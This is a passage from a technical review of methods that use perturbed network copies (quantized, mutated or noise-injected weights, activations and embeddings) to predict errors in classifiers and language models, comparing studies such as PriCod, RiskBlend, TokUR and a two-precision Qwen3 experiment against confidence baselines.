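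Across 182 combinations of data and compressed network, Li and colleagues report that PriCod improved on other rankings by an average of 7.4% to 55.9% on natural inputs. The ranges were similar on noisy inputs (7.9% to 52.9%) and adversarial ones (7.0% to 51.6%). If the largest gain on natural inputs is over a random order, which scores 0.5, PriCod's APFD would be about 0.78 and its strongest competitor's about 0.73. As with PRIMA, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from stability, because PriCod also uses an embedding that does not measure stability and a model trained on labelled errors.

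PriCod also differs from LCR in which network it tests. LCR looks for errors in the original network by comparing it with copies that are usually worse, while PriCod looks for errors in the compressed network by comparing it with the original, which is usually better. Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show how this affects the meaning of a disagreement. With activation inverse at a mutation rate of 0.005, an average copy changed the label of about 460 correctly classified images and 310 misclassified ones. The original was therefore wrong in about 40% of the disagreements, while the copy was wrong in at least 60%. These percentages would differ for a compressed network, which normally stays much closer to its original than these copies did, but disagreement with a better network is informative partly because that network is more often right.

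RiskBlend compares a classifier before and after an update to find regression faults, which are inputs that the old version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Srinivasan and Raphael give the example of a hospital that retrains its model for predicting readmissions and needs a doctor to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each prediction it checks.

The method combines four signals: how much the predicted probability changed, whether it crossed or came near the decision threshold, how much the similar cases in the training data changed, and how close the input is to known regression faults. For example, if the predicted probability of readmission falls from 0.8 to 0.3, it has changed by 0.5 and crossed the decision threshold of 0.5, so the first two signals are both high. A labelled validation set determines the weight of each signal.

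The experiments used four tabular datasets, five types of classifier and four ways of updating them. RiskBlend had the highest average APFD in all 80 combinations and beat the strongest competitor by up to 0.32. Confidence came close to RiskBlend only for linear classifiers on data with mostly categorical features, such as occupation.

These margins are far larger than those in the other comparisons, and much of the difference comes from how a regression fault is defined. It is an input that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, so its predicted label must have changed. Suppose an update changes 50 predictions out of 1,000, and 20 of the new ones are wrong. With only two classes, the old version must have got those 20 right, so all of them are regression faults, and a doctor who checks only the changed predictions will find them within 50 cases. Ranking by confidence spreads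 the faults through the list, because it also gives priority to doubtful predictions that the update didn't change. Errors that both versions make don't count as regression faults, so the experiment leaves out the stable errors that LCR misses.

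## Language models: what a perturbed copy adds to confidence

Khan and T tested whether an 8-bit copy of a language model is wrong more often when a coarser copy, with 3 to 6 bits, disagrees with it. They measured disagreement and plain confidence on the same answers, which the 2018 and 2019 image studies did not do.

The experiments used two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, which have about 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. The 8,398 multiple-choice questions came from three collections. There were 3,548 school science questions from ARC, which has an easy and a challenging set, 2,850 exam questions on 57 subjects from MMLU, and 2,000 questions from HellaSwag about choosing the most plausible ending of a passage. The model gives each option letter a raw score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so answering a question is much like classifying an image into one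 of four classes.

### How many answers rounding changes

Rounding can change many answers with little change in accuracy. The 6-bit copy of the smaller model disagreed with the 8-bit copy on 15.8% of the questions, or about 1,330 answers, but the 6-bit copy's accuracy was 49.8% and the 8-bit copy's was 49.5%. Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancelled out, and other changes replaced one wrong answer with another. Even the 8-bit copy disagreed with the 16-bit original on 5% of the questions.

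With a single coarser copy, the label change score is either 0 or 1. Its AUROC is then 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of wrong answers that change and the share of correct answers that change. The last two columns below follow from the published AUROC values and accuracies:

| Model and copy | Copy's accuracy | Answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Correct answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
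| 0.6B, 6 bits | 49.8% | 15.8% | 21% | 10% |
| 0.6B, 5 bits | 47.3% | 32.4% | 41% | 24% |
| 0.6B, 4 bits | 36.8% | 50.6% | 54% | 47% |
| 0.6B, 3 bits | 24.6% | 74.3% | 73% | 75% |
| 1.7B, 6 bits | 67.6% | 9.8% | 20% | 5% |
| 1.7B, 5 bits | 65.1% | 18.5% | 32% | 12% |
| 1.7B, 4 bits | 60.8% | 27.8% | 43% | 20% |

Wrong answers therefore change more often than correct ones in these language models too, unless the rounding is very coarse. The 3-bit copy of the smaller model answered at the level of chance, and the difference disappeared. (The 4-bit copy of the larger model used smaller rounding groups than the others, which reduces the damage.)

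### Disagreement compared with entropy

Khan and T used half of the questions to choose the best copy and disagreement score, then tested the choice on the other 4,199. For both models, the best choice was the 6-bit copy with the graded score, which is one minus the probability that the copy gives to the original answer. The table shows AUROC on the test half and the amount of weight data the computer must read for the extra run, relative to one 8-bit run.

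| Error score | Extra cost | 0.6B | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit answer | 0 | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| One minus highest probability | 0 | 0.680 | 0.766 |
| Disagreement with the 6-bit copy | 0.76 | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Confidence and disagreement combined | 0.76 | 0.691 | 0.770 |
| Reordered answer options | 1.00 | 0.732 | 0.809 |
| Confidence and reordered options combined | 1.00 | 0.742 | 0.815 |

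Disagreement alone ranked errors about as well as entropy, which requires no extra run. Combining disagreement with confidence raised AUROC over confidence alone by 0.009 on the smaller model (95% interval 0.002 to 0.015) and by 0.003 on the larger model, where the interval included zero (−0.001 to 0.006). On all 8,398 questions, with the combination always tested on questions it was not fitted on, the gains were 0.008 and 0.004, and both intervals were above zero.

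These gains have little practical effect. If the smaller model answers only the half of the questions it is most certain about, its accuracy is 62.3% when certainty is measured by entropy and 63.2% when it is measured by the combination. That is about 19 fewer errors in 2,100 answers.

The graded score did well mainly because it partly repeats the model's confidence. Khan and T also measured how much the margin shrank from the 8-bit to the 6-bit copy, which isolates the effect of the perturbation. On all the questions, the shrinkage had an AUROC of 0.489 on the smaller model and 0.531 on the larger one, close to chance. One reason may be that confident answers have larger margins to lose.

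The gain from adding disagreement to confidence also varied across question sets in a way a user could not have predicted. On the smaller model, AUROC rose by 0.020 on the easy science questions and 0.024 on the challenging ones, but there was no clear effect on MMLU or HellaSwag. On the larger model, the gain was 0.018 on HellaSwag and practically zero on the other three sets.

### What the controls rule out

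Rounding errors depend on the values of the weights, so they might disturb a model in a more informative way than random noise does. To test this, Khan and T added Gaussian noise with the same root-mean-square size as the errors from 4-bit rounding. The graded score had an AUROC of 0.550 with the rounded copy of the smaller model. With noise, it averaged 0.597 over three copies that used one noise level per weight matrix, and 0.511 over two copies whose noise level varied between small groups of weights. Individual noisy copies ranged from 0.468 to 0.649. Rounding had no visible advantage over random noise, so the signal seems to come from perturbing the weights in general.

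This control has two weaknesses. The researchers ran it only at the noise level of 4-bit rounding, where the copies were badly damaged, and not at the 6-bit level that gave the best results. Perturbations of equal size also did different amounts of damage, with the noisy copies changing between 45% and 68% of the answers.

A second control tested whether the small gain was real. Adding four inputs to a formula might improve it by chance, or because they repeat information already in the task and the entropy. Khan and T therefore shuffled the disagreement scores among questions from the same task with similar entropy, so that each question had another question's disagreement but the scores kept their relation to task and entropy. Over 20 shuffles, the gain averaged −0.0005 and never exceeded 0.0012, compared with 0.0082 for the real scores. Disagreement on a question therefore carries information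 about that answer beyond its entropy. This is direct evidence that perturbing the weights can add something to confidence, though very little.

Rounding the weights more coarsely did not give a stronger signal. On the smaller model, the AUROC of the graded score over all questions fell from 0.688 at 6 bits to 0.666 at 5 bits, 0.550 at 4 bits and 0.472 at 3 bits. The AUROC of the Jensen-Shannon divergence fell from 0.584 at 6 bits to 0.410 at 3 bits, where correct answers tended to have a higher divergence than wrong ones.

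This reversal happens because a nearly random copy diverges most from confident answers. Suppose a ruined copy gives each of four options a probability of 0.25. It diverges by 0.32 from an original that gives one option 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, but by only 0.03 from a less confident original with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Confident answers are more often correct, so the score tends to rate correct answers as less reliable than wrong ones.

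On the smaller model, disagreement and entropy had a rank correlation of 0.83, so they put the questions in a similar order. A second signal would be most useful among confident answers, but disagreement did slightly worse than entropy there. In the third of the questions with the lowest entropy, 29.5% of the answers were wrong, and the AUROC was 0.658 for disagreement and 0.673 for entropy.

Using more copies did not solve the problem either. LCR with four 4-bit copies, which is the share of copies that changed the answer, had an AUROC of 0.574. The copies' mutual information, the usual Bayesian measure of disagreement, had an AUROC of 0.500. All four copies were heavily damaged, so many mild perturbations might still do better.

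### Three confident answers

Khan and T published a few questions from the most confident third. The table shows three of them, with the probability that each run gave to the smaller model's original answer:

| Subject of the question | Original answer | 8-bit copy | 6-bit copy | Reordered options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What determines a state's foreign policy, according to systemic theories | wrong | 0.855 | 0.238 | 0.321 |
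| A characteristic of a developed country | wrong | 0.972 | 0.961 | 0.294 |
| What happens to water vapour in a rising air mass | correct | 0.816 | 0.309 | 0.764 |

The 6-bit copy revealed the error on the foreign policy question, which confidence had missed. But on the question about developed countries, it gave the same wrong answer with almost the same confidence. Shared, confident errors like this limit every method based on small weight changes. The answer about water vapour was correct, but the 6-bit copy's probability for it fell nearly as much as for the wrong answer about foreign policy, so disagreement wrongly flagged it as an error.

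Reordering the options separated these three answers correctly, but it can also give the wrong result. On another question, about a boy who pours milk over cereal, reordering lowered the model's confidence in its correct answer from 0.829 to 0.295.

### The cost of a second run

In this study, reordering the options was a better use of an extra run than running the 6-bit copy. The researchers moved each option one place along, ran the 8-bit copy again and matched the new probabilities to the original options. This raised AUROC to 0.732 on the smaller model, 0.049 higher than entropy. The extra 8-bit run reads about a third more weight data than a 6-bit run. Khan and T did not try reordered options with the 6-bit copy, which would have made the amount of data read equal.

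The reordered run also overlapped less with confidence, with a rank correlation of 0.47 with entropy. Language models often favour an option because of its place in the list. The 6-bit copy receives the options in the same order as the 8-bit copy and probably shares that preference, whereas reordering can reveal it. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders also raised accuracy from 49.5% to 52.3%.

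Both methods look worse when a larger model is available to answer the doubtful questions. Khan and T simulated a system in which the 0.6B model answers first and passes the most uncertain 20% of questions to the 1.7B model. One run of the larger model takes 3.2 units, so passing on 20% of questions adds an average of 0.64 units per question, less than the 0.76 needed to run the 6-bit copy on every question.

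| How the system picks questions | Accuracy with 20% passed on | Total extra cost | Accuracy of entropy at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 53.9% | 0.64 | 53.9% |
| Disagreement | 54.7% | 1.40 | 59.3% |
| Reordered options | 56.7% | 1.64 | 61.3% |

Picking questions at random gave 53.0%. Picking them by disagreement selects slightly better questions than picking by entropy, but it requires an extra run, and that computation could instead be used to send more than twice as many questions to the larger model. For the same total computation, the system is more accurate with entropy.

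Disagreement did not improve calibration either. The smaller model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 18 percentage points. A simple correction based on three confidence scores, fitted to labelled questions, reduced this gap to 1.4 points without any extra runs. With disagreement added to the correction, the gap was 2.0 points, which is not clearly different.

### Limits of the two-precision study

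The results come from two small models in one family, and both were often wrong. Khan and T simulated the rounding with the simplest method, and the tools used in practice lose less accuracy at the same number of bits. They did not test a 7-bit copy, so the best precision may lie between 6 and 8 bits. Larger models tolerate rounding better, which could make the signal cleaner or leave too few changed answers to be useful.

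Many ordinary questions have several reasonable answers, which is another difficulty that multiple-choice questions leave out. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) give the example of a question asking what it is called "when you mix up the letters of a word". Both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are valid answers, so a model can be uncertain without being wrong. They tested six uncertainty scores and found that all of them predicted errors better on unambiguous questions. None of these scores perturbs weights, but disagreement between perturbed copies would probably have the same weakness.

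### Noise in fine-tuned adapters

Random weight noise can also make a fine-tuned model less overconfident. A common way to fine-tune a language model is to leave its weights unchanged and train an adapter, a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) add Gaussian noise to one of the two small matrices after training and average the probabilities from ten noisy copies.

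The method sets the noise level with a rule much like the 90% accuracy rule for mutated image networks. It tries different levels on 500 training examples and keeps the highest one that changes the log loss by no more than 0.3%. This needs no further training, and the search took 7 to 15 minutes on one graphics processor in the fastest setting. The method also scales the noise so that its effect on the large weight matrix is equally strong in every direction that the adapter can change.

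On Llama-3.1-8B, the noise reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.4 to 11.6 percentage points on the challenging ARC questions. On college chemistry questions, which differed from the fine-tuning data, it reduced the gap from 32.5 to 14.6 points. Accuracy stayed about the same on tasks that resembled the fine-tuning data.

These experiments include a confidence baseline, the adapter without noise, but they do not show whether noise identifies errors better than its confidence does. The tasks are multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, and the main results are calibration, log loss and accuracy rather than AUROC. Averaging noisy copies usually lowers high probabilities, which improves an overconfident model's calibration even if the order of its answers stays the same. The simple correction that Khan and T used does the same without extra runs.

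### Written solutions and their length

A language model writes a free-form answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability. An error score for the answer must therefore combine many probabilities into one number. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) did this using perturbed weights. It added noise to the attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the earlier ones, and confined the noise to eight directions in each weight matrix.

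The original model wrote the solution to a mathematics problem, and two noisy copies then computed probabilities for each of its tokens. Zhang and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate the total uncertainty (the entropy of the averaged probabilities) and the mutual information (the disagreement between the copies), and summed each over the whole solution.

Their main comparison, which includes several confidence baselines, shows a large advantage for perturbation. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.825, against 0.554 for the log-likelihood, which is based on the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. But the log-likelihood was an average over the tokens, while total uncertainty was a sum, which grows with the length of the solution. Longer solutions are more often wrong, and for the 1-billion-weight Llama-3.2-1B,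 length alone had an AUROC of 0.763 on MATH500.

The appendix to *TokUR* includes the fairer comparison, in which all the scores are sums:

| Model and problems | Log-likelihood | Total uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MATH500 | 0.794 | 0.806 | 0.797 |
| 1B, GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.737 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| 1B, DeepScaleR (hard problems) | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| 8B, MATH500 | 0.814 | 0.825 | 0.829 |
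| 8B, GSM8K | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.783 |
| 8B, DeepScaleR | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.849 |

Total uncertainty still does better every time, but only by about 0.01. This gain may not come from disagreement among the noisy copies, because their average entropy, which excludes disagreement, matches total uncertainty to within 0.0005 in every row. The original model's summed entropy might do just as well, but Zhang and colleagues tested only its average over the tokens. Mutual information, the part of total uncertainty that measures disagreement, beats the log-likelihood on the harder problems but does worse on GSM8K, and the differences nearly cancel out.

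Averaging each score over the tokens removes most of the effect of length. On the 1B model, the averaged mutual information had an AUROC of 0.616 on MATH500, compared with 0.554 for the averaged log-likelihood. But another confidence score, which also uses the probabilities of likely tokens that the model did not generate, reached 0.718 without any perturbation.

Disagreement helped slightly more in choosing between solutions. Zhang and colleagues had the 1B model write 16 solutions to each MATH500 problem, kept the best-ranked tenth and took the most common answer. When they ranked solutions by mutual information averaged over tokens, 28.3% of the answers were correct, compared with 26.4% for log-likelihood averaged the same way. With 256 solutions per problem, the figures were 39.4% and 38.6%.

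### Noise on the activations

In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) perturbed the activations, which are the values that pass between a model's layers, instead of the weights. A hallucination is a plausible but wrong answer. The standard way to detect one is to have the model write several answers, choosing each token with some randomness, and measure how much the final answers differ. The entropy of the final answers, which measures this disagreement, is zero if three attempts at a problem agree and 0.64 if they end in 3, 3 and 4.

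For each attempt, Liu and colleagues also drew random positive noise and added it to the activations in roughly the top third of the layers. They argue that this resembles perturbing the weights. If a neuron receives inputs of 1, 2 and 3 and all its weights rise by 0.1, its weighted sum rises by 0.6, just as if 0.6 had been added directly. This equivalence holds only if all of a neuron's weights change by the same amount and its inputs add up to about the same total for every question. Independent noise changes each weight by a different amount, so it does not meet the first condition.

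These are the AUROC values for ten attempts per question, without and with noise:

| Model | GSM8K | CSQA (common sense) | TriviaQA (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.765 → 0.796 | 0.759 → 0.778 |
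| Llama-2-7B | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

Noise improved detection in almost every case, by an average of 0.046 on arithmetic, 0.020 on common sense and 0.011 on facts. The gains on arithmetic are much larger than those from weight perturbation in the fair comparisons by Khan and T or by Zhang and colleagues, likely in part because the baseline is weaker. It counts how often ten final answers agree but ignores the probabilities the model gave them, so a second source of variation can add more.

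A test on TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B supports this explanation. The confidence baseline, an entropy calculated from the model's probabilities for the sampled answers and adjusted for their length, had an AUROC of 0.793 without noise and 0.799 with it. Four other measures, which compare the answers' wording, meaning or internal features, reached at most 0.789 with noise.

Liu and colleagues selected the noise level for each model and dataset on validation questions. Using one relative noise level for all three datasets still raised AUROC for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K from 0.765 to 0.799, about half the gain from the level chosen for that model and dataset. Adding noise takes almost no computation, but the method needs ten complete answers to every question with or without the noise.

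### Finding the first wrong step

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, tried to find where the reasoning in a solution first goes wrong. They perturbed embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens before its first layer. Low confidence can be misleading for this task. In one of their examples, Llama-3.1-8B solves a puzzle about football players who swap positions. It gave a probability of only 0.252 to "At" as the first word of a sentence that could have started equally well with "After" or "Now".

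Earlier in the same solution, the model wrote that Claire is now the "left" midfielder, when the correct word is "right". It gave "left" a probability of 0.773, so confidence alone would not flag the error. When Wen and colleagues added a tiny amount of noise to the embeddings, the probability of "left" fell to 0.696, while the probability of "At" barely changed, to 0.248.

The random version of the method adds noise 20 times to all the embeddings of the question and solution and measures how much the log-probability of each token varies. An adversarial version changes the embeddings once, in the direction that most reduces the probability of the whole solution, and records how far each token's log-probability falls. Each sentence then gets the score of its most sensitive token.

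Wen and colleagues compared these scores with confidence and with *TokUR*'s weight noise on 300 faulty solutions per model to mathematics problems and another 300 to logic problems. A language model, GPT-5.6, marked the first wrong sentence in each, and people agreed with 93.9% of the marks they checked. The table shows how often that sentence was among the 10% that each method ranked as most uncertain:

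| Model and problems | Token probability | Weight noise | Random embedding noise | Adversarial embedding change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 19% | 27% | 40% | 45% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics | 21% | 26% | 33% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 16% | 28% | 31% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, logic | 21% | 27% | 33% | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, logic | 27% | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B, logic | 15% | 25% | 28% | 35% |

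Weight noise did better than token probability in all six comparisons, finding the first wrong sentence in 27% of the solutions on average, compared with 20%. Its advantage was larger here than at deciding whether a whole answer is wrong. Token probabilities partly reflect a free choice of wording, as with "At", and multiple-choice answers leave much less room for such choices. Embedding noise did better still, but it changes the input rather than the model.

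The advantage did not carry over to factual errors. When the models wrote short biographies of celebrities, both kinds of embedding perturbation detected false claims with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.68. Writing several biographies and comparing their claims reached 0.78 to 0.89. Wen and colleagues suggest that false facts often have little connection to the preceding text, so perturbing that text doesn't affect them much.

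Extra runs also add relatively little time when answers are long, because a model has to write its tokens one after another but can process a finished text in a single run. Llama-3.1-8B took 12.8 seconds on average to write a solution, and the 20 noisy runs added 0.9 seconds, or about 7%. The adversarial version added 0.28 seconds. For an image classifier, however, 20 perturbed runs take 20 times as much computation as the original prediction.

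### Models with more than 8 billion weights

None of these studies perturbed the weights of a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Khan and T could not run a 4-billion-parameter model because it needed more than their 6 gigabytes of memory. Wen and colleagues tested two larger models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-27B, but did not add noise to the weights because that would have required special code for each model.

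The evidence for larger models therefore comes from perturbing activations and embeddings. Activation noise raised AUROC by about 0.02 on each of the three datasets for Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model. On graduate-level science questions, ranking sentences by the adversarial embedding change put the first wrong sentence in the top 10% for 32% of faulty solutions by gpt-oss-20b, compared with 21% for token probability. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 36% and 23%. Each percentage is based on only 100 solutions, so its standard error is about 4 to 5 percentage points.

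Khan and T's results from two models only weakly suggest what weight perturbation would add at larger sizes. The AUROC of entropy rose from 0.682 in the smaller model to 0.767 in the larger one, while the gain from adding disagreement fell from 0.009 to 0.003. Both models are far smaller than the leading ones. Companies keep the weights of many leading models private, so only their developers could run the test on them.
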